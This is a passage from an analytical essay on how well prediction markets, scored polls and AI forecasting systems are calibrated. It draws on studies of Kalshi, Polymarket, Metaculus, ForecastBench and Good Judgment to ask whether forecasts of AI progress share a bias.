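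Smaller platforms report similar results. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analysed 1,141 markets that Hypermind had run since 2014. With prices grouped into five-point bands, the average gap between the price and how often the event happened was under one percentage point. This is Hypermind's own analysis, and the gap is surprisingly small. If each market supplied one yes-or-no forecast and the forecasts were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, luck alone would produce an average gap of about four points. The analysis therefore probably includes many prices from each market, or mostly prices close to 0 or 100%.

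Dickerson and colleagues concluded in their preprint that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) reprints in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is more cautious and emphasizes systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms' probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections.

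Technology is the closest of these areas to AI, and an error in that direction would be the opposite of the one made by people who expected slow progress. The two findings are compatible, though, because forecasters may well expect launches too early and benchmark scores too low. Many technology questions are about whether a company will do something by a deadline, and companies are often late. Benchmark questions are about how capable the systems will be once they arrive.

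### Calibration by subject, horizon and trade size

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined these differences in 353 million trades on 429,000 yes-or-no contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le fitted the log-odds formula that organisers use for recalibration, with slope *a* and constant *c*, to market prices and outcomes. The fitted formula estimates how often events at a given price happened. If *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, prices are calibrated. When *c* is 0, an *a* above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so long shots are too expensive and favourites too cheap, while an *a* below 1 means prices are too extreme. When *a* is 1, a positive *c* means events happen more often than prices imply at every level.

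Le fitted the formula separately for six subjects, nine horizons and four trade sizes on Kalshi, and the slope *a* differed widely. The last two columns of the table show the result of applying *a* without *c* to prices from more than a month before a contract closes.

| Subject (Kalshi) | Slope, 24–48 hours before close | Slope, over a month before close | What 10 cents means | What 70 cents means |
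|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 | 2% | 81% |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.74 | 2% | 81% |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.36 | 5% | 76% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 | 5% | 76% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 | 7% | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 | 11% | 69% |

Political markets showed the most consistent pattern, with prices too close to 50% at almost every horizon, and the same was true on Polymarket. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, with a slope of 0.69 in the final hour. A second method that does not assume the formula gave similar results. When a contract cost 75 cents, political events happened about 89% of the time and weather events about 69%.

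Prices also tend to be less well calibrated at long horizons. The average slope across all subjects and trade sizes rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. If AI contracts follow that average, a 10-cent contract that resolves in several months has roughly a 5% chance of paying out. But Le has no technology category. On Polymarket, technology launches fall into an "other" group with celebrity events and meme markets. Le excludes this group, which makes up 42.5% of the markets, from the comparison.

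Some of the variation in the table is chance. Every trade in a contract has the same outcome, and contracts on the same event often have related outcomes, so Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades amount to far fewer independent observations. After allowing for this conservatively, Le found that about half of the variation in slopes was estimation noise. The pattern in politics still holds because it is large and appears on both platforms.

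In most subjects on Kalshi, the size of a trade made little difference to calibration, although people who know something have a reason to bet heavily. But in politics, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so prices were less well calibrated in large trades. On Polymarket, the gap was about half as big and could have been due to chance.

This pattern doesn't necessarily contradict the Iowa result, where the bigger investors seemed less biased. When someone makes a large purchase of an underpriced favourite, the buyer has made a good decision and the seller a mistake, but the data record both at the same bad price. Le treats the pattern as a fact that still needs an explanation.

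### Who pays for the favourite-longshot bias

Slopes above 1 are a form of favourite-longshot bias, and they imply that people who buy long shots lose money on average to those who sell to them. If the political slope of 1.73 is accurate, somebody who bought every 10-cent contract more than a month before it closed would lose about 78% of their money on average, while somebody who bought every 90-cent contract would gain about 9%, before fees.

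One explanation is that traders can buy more low-priced contracts than they can sell with the same budget. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross summarise this argument by the economists Potters and Wit. A trader with $10 who thinks a 10-cent contract is too cheap can buy 100 of them, but one who thinks it is too expensive can sell only about 11, because each sale ties up roughly 90 cents. Equal numbers of optimists and pessimists with equal budgets would therefore push the price up. The Iowa markets showed no such tendency, but their contracts paid out in proportion to the vote, so a contract on a minor candidate rarely became worthless.

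The budget limit may not be the cause of the bias. Le notes that economists have also proposed attitudes to risk, misjudged probabilities and differences in information as causes, and warns against choosing one without evidence from the market in question. Other recent studies, including one of Kalshi by Bürgi and colleagues, have found biases that differ among traders and are large enough to matter financially.

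The cause of the favourite-longshot bias matters for AI forecasts. If long shots are overpriced because traders have limited budgets, the bias pulls prices toward 50% and affects a 10-cent contract on rapid progress and a 10-cent contract on stagnation alike. A shared, mistaken expectation of slow progress would raise the price of the stagnation contract and lower the price of the rapid-progress contract, and correcting for the favourite-longshot bias would leave that error in place or make it worse.

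### A shared bias that nobody opposed

The clearest field case of a shared bias in prices comes from Chen, Zhu and Zheng's study of Manifold. Final prices were 4.4 percentage points too high in markets on people's own plans but much closer for outside events. The platform's design can't explain the difference, because both kinds of market used play money and the same trading rules. People also have little reason to hope that a stranger fails to finish a thesis by Friday, whereas supporters of Bush and Dukakis hoped for opposite results.

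Suppose such a plan trades at 60% and the right probability is 55.6%. In theory, anyone who knows this can profit by selling. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with *b* set to $100, a trader who moves the price from 60% to 55.6% expects to earn about 40 cents. Correcting a 30-point error, from 30% to 60%, would earn about $19. The reward grows roughly with the square of the error, so a market gives traders very little incentive to correct a bias of a few points.

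The seller also risks trading against the person who made the plan, who knows more about it than anyone else and can work harder to make it succeed. A sensible stranger might therefore leave the price alone even if they knew that most plans fail. This would explain why so much of the late correction came from creators, once they could see they would miss the deadline.

Some of the overpricing could also come from kindness, since betting against a friend's goal is a little rude and encouraging them with play money costs little. The 4.4-point bias might shrink in larger markets. But the conditions that let it survive are common: most participants lean the same way, the few who might disagree are unsure of themselves, and being right earns little.

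Markets on AI progress meet only some of these conditions. They attract many more traders than a market on a stranger's thesis would, and traders could profit well from correcting a 20-point error in a forecast benchmark score. But the few who disagree with the market may be no more confident than the other traders.

### What a pooled test can hide

Good calibration over a million questions is weak evidence of good calibration on any small class of them. A hypothetical example is a set of 2,000 questions, all priced at 30%, with errors in the directions that Dickerson and colleagues found.

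| Questions priced at 30% | Number | Happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 1,000 | 370 | 37% |
| Technology: product launches | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Technology: AI benchmark scores | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All technology | 1,000 | 230 | 23% |
| All questions | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

The whole set is perfectly calibrated, but its election prices are seven points too low and its technology prices seven points too high. A careful reader might then lower every technology forecast from 30% to 23%. That improves the forecasts for product launches but worsens those for AI scores, which should have been 50%. Their Brier penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.07. In a real case, such a correction would have moved Manifold's 4% price for a high FrontierMath score the wrong way.

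Wording can hide a bias even within a single class. Suppose traders expect slower progress than actually occurs. If half of the questions are about whether a score will pass some level and half are about whether it will stay below that level, prices will be too low on the first half and too high on the second. When every price is 50%, and 70% of the first half and 30% of the second resolve Yes, the combined frequency is exactly 50% and Le's *c* is zero. To detect the bias, a researcher has to recode each question so that Yes always means faster progress.

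After the class is separated and recoded, it may contain too few independent results to judge its calibration. With 100 unrelated questions priced at 30%, luck would typically move the observed frequency by about five points, so a frequency of 50% would be clear evidence of bias. But benchmark results are correlated. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.2, 100 questions provide only about as much information as five independent ones, and luck typically moves the frequency by about 21 points, so the same 20-point gap would be almost no evidence of bias.

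Calibration is especially hard to check for rare events. In May 2026, Scientific American reported that Polymarket traders had put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19% soon after an outbreak on a cruise ship, and later at 5%, with about $14 million traded. Researchers doubt how well such markets forecast outbreaks. Both prices are hard to check because there are few new outbreaks to compare them with, and adding more questions about sport and share prices does not help.

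Studies of resolved contracts can also mislead about long horizons. For example, a market might correctly price 100 contracts at 40%, each on whether a different AI milestone will arrive before 2030. If ten of the milestones arrive by the end of 2026, those ten contracts resolve Yes, but none of the other 90 can resolve No before 2030. Someone who counted only the resolved contracts at that point would find that every event priced at 40% had happened, and would conclude that the market badly underestimated AI progress. Counting only contracts whose deadlines have passed avoids that mistake, but excludes all 100 of these contracts until 2030.

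## Head-to-head tests of markets, scored polls and AI forecasters

A market's resolved contracts can reveal errors in its prices, but not whether another method would have done better. Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because they depend on how predictable the questions were. A forecaster who always gives the right probability averages 0.09 on events that each have a 10% chance of happening, and 0.25 on events that each have a 50% chance.

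Giving two forecasters the same questions also makes luck matter less, because a run of surprises worsens both scores. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average. Distinguishing that lead from chance takes about 340 questions if both answer the same ones, but about 1,700 each if they answer different ones, even equally difficult ones.

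*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons why a market might beat a poll without being a better way to find out what people believe. Traders choose to trade, so they may be more interested or better informed than survey respondents. They also see one another's offers. And a market price gives some opinions more weight than others, while pollsters usually report a plain average.

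### Forecasters assigned at random

The Good Judgment Project controlled for differences between people by randomly assigning some volunteers to a prediction market and others to a scored poll. The project was a research team in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and co-authors published the comparison, which covered more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons.

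In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The researchers then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and recalibrated the result. With these adjustments, team polls beat the market prices, with the largest advantage early in long-running questions. Some of that lead may come from discussion within the teams rather than from polling.

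Dana and colleagues, who come from the same project, describe the adjustments in detail.

- Recency: the formula keeps only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question, because older ones miss later news.
- Skill: each forecaster gets a weight from 0.1 to 1 based on past Brier scores, and the formula raises that weight to the fourth power. The best forecaster then counts 10,000 times as much as the worst and about 11 times as much as one halfway between them.
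- Recalibration: the formula moves the combined forecast away from 50%, using the log-odds adjustment with *a* at 2 and *c* at 0. A forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

The researchers chose these settings using other forecasters' results from an earlier year, so they did not tune them to the questions they were scoring.

Skill weighting shifts influence to more accurate forecasters in a poll, as the movement of money does in a market, and it can work faster. In the earlier example of ten forecasters, nine believe 30% when the right probability is 60%. After ten resolved questions, the unbiased forecaster has an 83% chance of having the best record. In that case, the formula gives the other nine almost no weight and the combined forecast is 60%, while a market with the same ten people would typically have reached only 43%. In the remaining 17% of cases, the nine have the better record and the combined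 forecast is 30%. Recalibration makes both results worse, turning 60% into 69% and 30% into 16%. If all ten share the bias, skill weighting cannot remove it.

### Asking the traders what they believe

In the tournament's third year, the project assigned 535 volunteers to a market and required them to state a probability before placing each order. Dana and colleagues compared these stated beliefs with the market's prices on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal before 2014. The same people traded and stated beliefs while looking at the same information. The table halves the study's Brier scores, which converts them from a 0-to-2 scale to the usual 0-to-1 scale.

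| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.125 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.109 |
| The same, moved away from 50% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the price and the adjusted beliefs | 0.105 |

Dropping old forecasts and weighting by skill produced about 90% of the improvement, and recalibration about 10%. The adjusted beliefs scored slightly better than the prices, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). Averaging the price with the adjusted beliefs gave the same score as the beliefs alone, but it beat the price much more consistently, on 85% of the questions (*p* = 0.004). The traders evidently had information that the price did not reflect.

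Prices were more accurate than beliefs just before a question resolved, but less accurate months earlier. When the gap between the best buying and selling offers was close to zero, the two methods were about equally accurate three months before resolution. When the gap was ten points, they were equal at about a month and a half, so beliefs were more accurate for longer in thinly traded markets. The researchers had suspected that traders avoid tying up money in distant questions, or that informed traders could find nobody to trade with, but they found little support for either explanation. The early advantage of beliefs came mostly from separating likely events from unlikely ones, and including beliefs from unmatched orders didn't help.

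Early on, both methods overestimated how often events would happen. In the first half of the questions' lives, events that the market priced between 41% and 50% happened only about 25% of the time. Recalibration with *a* at 2 only lowers 45% to 40%, still far too high. Correcting the rest would take a negative *c*, which the formula did not include.

The study has two main limits as evidence for polls. The volunteers stated their beliefs while looking at the market's prices, so those beliefs already contained the market's information, and a poll without a market might do worse. The volunteers were also unusually well educated and keen, and had no reason to hide their opinions. Nobody's pay depended on accuracy, so a market with real money might do better.

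### Jars of coins and unreleased phones

Laboratory tests are better for studying a shared bias, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019), in *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, had 144 students estimate the value of four jars of coins, worth €25 on average. After handling a jar for 15 seconds, students underestimated its value by an average of €7.09. The researchers then told some students the number of €1 coins, told others the number of 20-cent coins as well, and told the best informed the number of 5-cent coins too. The rest learned nothing more. The average underestimate fell to €3.94.

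The students then traded in groups of eight. When they could trade continuously, prices were clearly closer to the true value than the mean or median of the students' estimates. These prices were also more accurate than those from a format in which everyone submitted sealed orders.

This is good evidence that a market can reduce a shared bias, but the conditions favoured the market. Two of the eight traders in each group knew the value of every coin except the 1-cent ones. For one jar worth €24.51, they knew it held at least €23.25, so buying below that price carried no risk. Nobody could sell jars they didn't own, which limited how far the other traders could push the price down. The study also compared the market with plain averages and medians, and a poll that gave more weight to the best-informed students might have done about as well as the market.

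In *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems*, Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran compared markets with group discussion, the method most firms use. They put 96 students into groups of four. Twelve groups traded shares in five mobile phones that were not yet on sale, and the other twelve discussed the phones and agreed on a forecast of each one's market share among students. Both methods ranked the phones correctly when averaged over their twelve groups. But results varied much less among the trading groups, which matters to a firm that will hold only one meeting.

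One influential member could mislead a discussion group, while traders gave too much weight to their own taste in phones. The measure of accuracy was rough because sales figures did not exist yet. The researchers instead compared the forecasts with a survey of 134 people, which had a margin of error of about six to eight points for each phone.

### Superforecasters against Polymarket

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' forecasts, has compared those forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a real-money market. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* covered 25 interest-rate meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks, each of which could end in a rise, a cut or no change. The superforecasters had a better average Brier score, 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126. Compared day by day, they were more accurate 76% of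 the time.

Karvetski is a data scientist at Good Judgment, so the company was testing its own product. But the comparison includes every day for which both sources had forecasts, which limits the opportunity to pick favourable cases. The 1,756 daily forecasts provide much less evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would, because they concern only 25 meetings, and central banks often respond to the same economic conditions.

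Part of the superforecasters' advantage may be that they are more confident than the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. Le found that prices on several subjects were too close to 50% at long horizons. If that is also true of central-bank markets, recalibrating the Polymarket prices, which Karvetski's comparison left unadjusted, might close some of the gap.

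### AI forecasters against people

Metaculus runs the cleanest comparison of AI and human forecasters. A team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability of the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower than the professionals'. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the scores so far.

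| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). That *p*-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could be somewhat better or worse than the professionals. In either case, they have closed most of a 20-point gap in about a year. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

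In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that people and bots enter together, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In early July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, 40 ahead of the best human. Bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, cautions that these rankings are more like exhibition results than strict tests. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the order a lot.

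ForecastBench comes closest to comparing AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an update from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected parity for November 2026. The institute's later update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), found that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them. If the best system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a result at least as favourable to the superforecasters would occur 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

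Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. The superforecasters in the test gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, whereas the company's own superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that the newer AI systems answered none of the same questions. Its author, Hatch, runs Good Judgment and has an interest in the result, but the institute confirms the lack of overlap and says that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also objected that with so many AI systems taking the test every two weeks, one of them will eventually beat the human score by luck.

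The adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score on each question, so it measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than the market. This is fair only if beating the market is equally easy on every set of questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market when prices are near 50%, but allowing for this barely changed the superforecasters' result. Their lead over the market was 0.017 on 57 questions, while Cassi's was 0.022 on a different set, and the margins of error overlap heavily. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. A comparison on shared questions would be much stronger evidence than either side has offered.

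### How much AI forecasters add to the price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that, in the institute's own earlier analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. The superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

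Dominus compared versions of the same models that did and did not see the market price. Converted to Brier scores, the models scored about 0.235 without the price, close to the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. With the price they scored about 0.102. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085, so the models' adjustments made the price less accurate.

As of 11 August 2026, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The comparison is strict because the benchmark uses the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price forecasters saw. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market significantly. Testing those two alone would give *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017, and other people had singled them out before Dominus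 ran the analysis.

Vaticinus Research (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, using 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Leading models added almost no information to a well-traded market's price, and newer models added no more than older ones. In the one round with public human forecasts, superforecasters added about ten times as much as the models. Vaticinus is a forecasting firm. Its result concerns leading models in general, and specialised systems like Cassi's, which search for news and combine several models, may add more.

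*TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with market prices. Seven beat the market on questions priced as toss-ups, but all ten lost to it on questions priced as nearly settled. When a Claude model disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, the outcome favored Claude's forecast in 81% of 68 cases on toss-ups, but in only 20% of 81 cases on nearly settled questions. AI traders would therefore be most useful if they bet heavily only when market prices were close to even.

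In the simplest models, traders who copy the price do not bias a market, because a trader with logarithmic utility who agrees with the price buys nothing. A scored poll is more vulnerable, because each copied forecast pulls the poll's result toward the market price. If market traders underestimate the pace of AI progress, a poll full of copied forecasts will have the same error and will look like independent confirmation of it.

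### Whether AI errors cancel

AI traders who form their own views can correct human bias only if their errors differ from people's. In *TimeSeek*, the correlation between the size of the models' errors and the size of the market's ranged from 0.19 to 0.41, so the models and the market often struggled with different questions. Averaging their forecasts could help, though the model with the lowest correlation was one of the weaker forecasters.

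The models' errors are much more similar to one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, with a range from 0.74 to 0.82. The average was 0.78 when the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data. By the formula for correlated forecasters, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation between copies of one model ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, so ten copies are worth about 1.6 independent forecasters for Llama and 1.2 for Mistral. More capable models may not reduce this similarity. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals that lean the same way, cites a study of more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most closely correlated errors.

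Such correlations can exaggerate how much bias the models share. If two forecasters correctly give 50% to a series of coin tosses, their errors are perfectly correlated, because both miss by the same amount in the same direction every time. Some of the 0.77 correlation probably comes from such unavoidable uncertainty. The comparison with people is also rough, because their usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from earlier research on other questions.

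The Metaculus results suggest that adding more bots to a team does not necessarily improve its forecasts. The ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals in summer 2026, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The weaker bots may have lowered the score, since the researchers did not give better bots more weight when they combined the forecasts. But averaging would have removed most of the weaker bots' errors if those errors had been independent.

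AI traders could move a price a long way in either direction. Suppose the market in the ten-person example stands at 33% when the right probability is 60%, and AI traders join with as much money as the ten people have together. The price rises to 46% if the AI traders all believe 60%, and falls to 26% if they all believe 20%. Adding more AI traders who also believe 20%, with more money, would push the price even further from the right probability.

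Instructions can also lead AI forecasters to make the same error. Metaculus gives all its own bots nearly the same prompt, which advises them to lean toward the status quo because most things change slowly. This is sensible on most questions, since about two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in its spring bot tournament resolved No. But if AI progress is unusually fast, the same advice will push many bots to underestimate it. The studies of correlated errors do not separate questions about AI from other questions, so they cannot show whether AI forecasters share people's tendency to underestimate progress.

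### Reported profits

Astral Codex Ten reports that some founders of AI forecasting companies claim large profits from their systems. One claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% and prediction markets by similar margins. The blog's author believes them but published no trading records, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The measured results are tournament scores, including a win by Preseen's bot over every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions.

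According to Good Judgment's summary of a Financial Times test, an AI system only matched the market's accuracy on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, and its explanations cited Polymarket and another tracker of market expectations. The test used past meetings, with controls meant to keep later information out of the model.

If the Kalshi claim is true, it shows that AI traders can find mispriced contracts, but it is weak evidence that they correct errors about AI progress. Turning $35 into $2 million takes nearly 16 doublings, which is possible in seven months only with contracts that resolve or change price quickly. The founder told the blog that easy money on Kalshi was limited and that competitors with similar systems were now pursuing it too. Traders seeking quick returns have less reason to tie up money for years in a contract on AI progress, so they may take longer to correct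 errors in its price.

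## The record on AI progress: forecasting platforms and traded markets

AI questions that have resolved offer the most direct check on whether forecasters share a bias about AI. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to collect forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and the tournament offered participants prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested whether the forecasts had been too high or too low.

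### Where the true values fell

The questions covered scores on machine-learning benchmarks, computing power, the number of papers in particular branches of machine learning, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. For each question, Metaculus combined its users' forecasts into a probability distribution. Prieto calculated the percentage of that distribution that lay below the actual value. For example, if the forecast gave a 90% chance that a score would be under 60, and the score was 60, the actual value was at the 90th percentile.

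When forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, about a tenth of the true values fall in each tenth of the percentile range. If forecasters expect too little progress, the true values cluster near the top. Prieto reversed the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant AI had moved faster than expected.

Overall, forecasts on the 69 questions showed no sign of bias. But benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly than expected. Economic measures were also slightly lower than forecast, though chance could explain that. Opposite errors can cancel completely in a test like this, as in the following invented example.

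| Where the true value fell in the forecast | 32 benchmark questions | 32 questions on computing and papers | All 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Second quarter | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Third quarter | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Highest quarter | 14 | 2 | 16 |

The forecasts look excellent if you see only the last column. The pooled test also misses modest biases, because with 69 questions it detects a problem only if the share of true values below some percentile is at least about 16 percentage points away from what it should be.

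Prieto suggests that the split may mean AI improved quickly on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lagged behind, but gives reasons to doubt this. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and sometimes have no graphics chips. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference dates. Graphics chips were also scarce and expensive during the pandemic, and people can fail to foresee that without misunderstanding AI.

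### How informative the forecasts were

Metaculus scores a forecast of a quantity against a flat forecast, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The score is the logarithm of how many times more probability the forecast put near the true value than the flat forecast did, so a flat forecast scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, and the average for all such questions on the site was 2.17. If these are natural logarithms, the tournament forecasts typically put about twice as much probability near the true value as the flat forecast did, and forecasts across the site put nearly nine times as much.

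About 30% of the tournament forecasts did worse than the flat one. That is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it may seem, because even a perfect forecast of the total of two dice does worse than a flat forecast a third of the time, when the total is 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12. The comparison with the rest of the site may also be unfair, because Prieto scored each forecast when its question closed, and many of the AI questions closed a year or more before the answer was known. Within the tournament, longer horizons were not associated with lower scores, but the margin of error is wide. If Prieto measured horizons in days, an extra year could still lower the score by as much as 0.7 points.

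Forecasts that were too optimistic about progress were often far off and tended to be too confident. The true value was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th, although with calibrated forecasts it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often. In an earlier Metaculus contest with a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, the average score was 1.766 and Prieto found no bias, but only 11 of the contest's numerical questions had resolved.

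Metaculus published its own analysis in 2023, after a critic had described its performance on yes-or-no AI questions as near chance. The critic's Brier score of 0.237 (lower is better) came from a subset of the questions. Metaculus calculated a score of 0.207 for its Community Prediction on all 64 that had resolved, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. It also argued that 0.207 isn't necessarily a bad score, because even a forecaster who always gives the right probability does worse, on average, on events whose probability is between about 29% and 71%. In a simulation that assumed the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

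*Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) compares the Community Prediction with a rule that predicts from how often earlier questions in the same category had resolved Yes. On AI questions, the rule scored 0.248 and the Community Prediction 0.210 (lower is better), so the forecasts contained some information, but not much. A forecaster could get 0.210 by answering 54% for every event that happened and 46% for every event that didn't. On all subjects together, the Community Prediction scored 0.127, so its advantage over always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, was about three times as large as on AI. AI questions may be harder, and the score does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

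Metaculus also publishes a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the combined forecast away from 50%. On yes-or-no AI questions it scored between 0.160 and 0.182, depending on the analysis, which is clearly better than the Community Prediction. On 88 AI questions about quantities it did slightly worse, scoring 0.103 against 0.096 on a measure that averages the Brier scores of every "will it be below this value?" question. Responding to a reader, Metaculus explained that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on its worst AI questions and that the adjustment had increased this overconfidence. Prieto's over-optimistic forecasts show a similar overconfidence. A formula that sharpens forecasts on most subjects can therefore make forecasts of AI quantities worse.

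### One fast year

All these analyses treat the questions as independent evidence. But AI questions are correlated, because one new training method can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks in the same few months.

Suppose that forecasts of 30 benchmark scores are perfectly calibrated, and that the surprise on each one is

surprise = (*Y* + *e*)/√2,

where *Y* is a factor common to the whole field that year and *e* is particular to the benchmark. Both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and both follow the normal curve. The score beats its median forecast whenever *e* is greater than −*Y*. In a year when *Y* is 1, this happens for 84% of benchmarks, or about 25 of the 30. Somebody who treated the 30 results as independent would calculate that unbiased forecasts produce such a lopsided result about once in 6,000 tries. But *Y* is 1 or more in about one year out of six.

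Prieto found statistically significant differences between benchmarks and the other question types (*p* < 0.01), but the calculation assumed that the questions were independent. If a common factor drove the results within each type, the tournament provided closer to four independent results than to 69. The Metaculus simulation also assumed that its 64 questions resolved independently, so luck could produce a wider range of scores than the simulation showed. Adding more benchmarks from the same year helps very little. A researcher would need about eight separate years to have an 80% chance of detecting a shared bias as large as one standard deviation of *Y*.

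Results from other years point in different directions. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, cited by Prieto, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's analysis of a survey of forecasts for 2025 found nearly the reverse of the tournament's pattern, with benchmark forecasts mostly close and AI companies' revenue almost twice the median forecast. In 2026, Manifold's traders badly underestimated the top FrontierMath score. A correction fitted to the 2023 results would have raised benchmark forecasts and lowered economic ones, making the 2025 revenue forecast even less accurate.

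### What traders bet on

Traded AI contracts mostly concern a narrower set of events. Asterisk counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket in early 2026, with about $25 million in trades on which company would have the best model on a given date. Markets on risks such as wars had attracted $3.8 billion. In one Kalshi series, traders bet on which AI is best that week, and Kalshi settles the bets using Arena, where users vote on models' answers. The article's author, who runs an AI forecasting company and once worked for Metaculus, thinks these markets are too low in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy.

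The short horizon of these contracts limits how much they can reveal about beliefs on AI progress. A contract on the best model next Friday depends mainly on which company is about to release something. Extra trading also seems to help mainly in longer markets. In Asterisk's sample of Kalshi and Polymarket markets, higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the total, but there was no significant relationship in shorter ones. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect which questions attract money.

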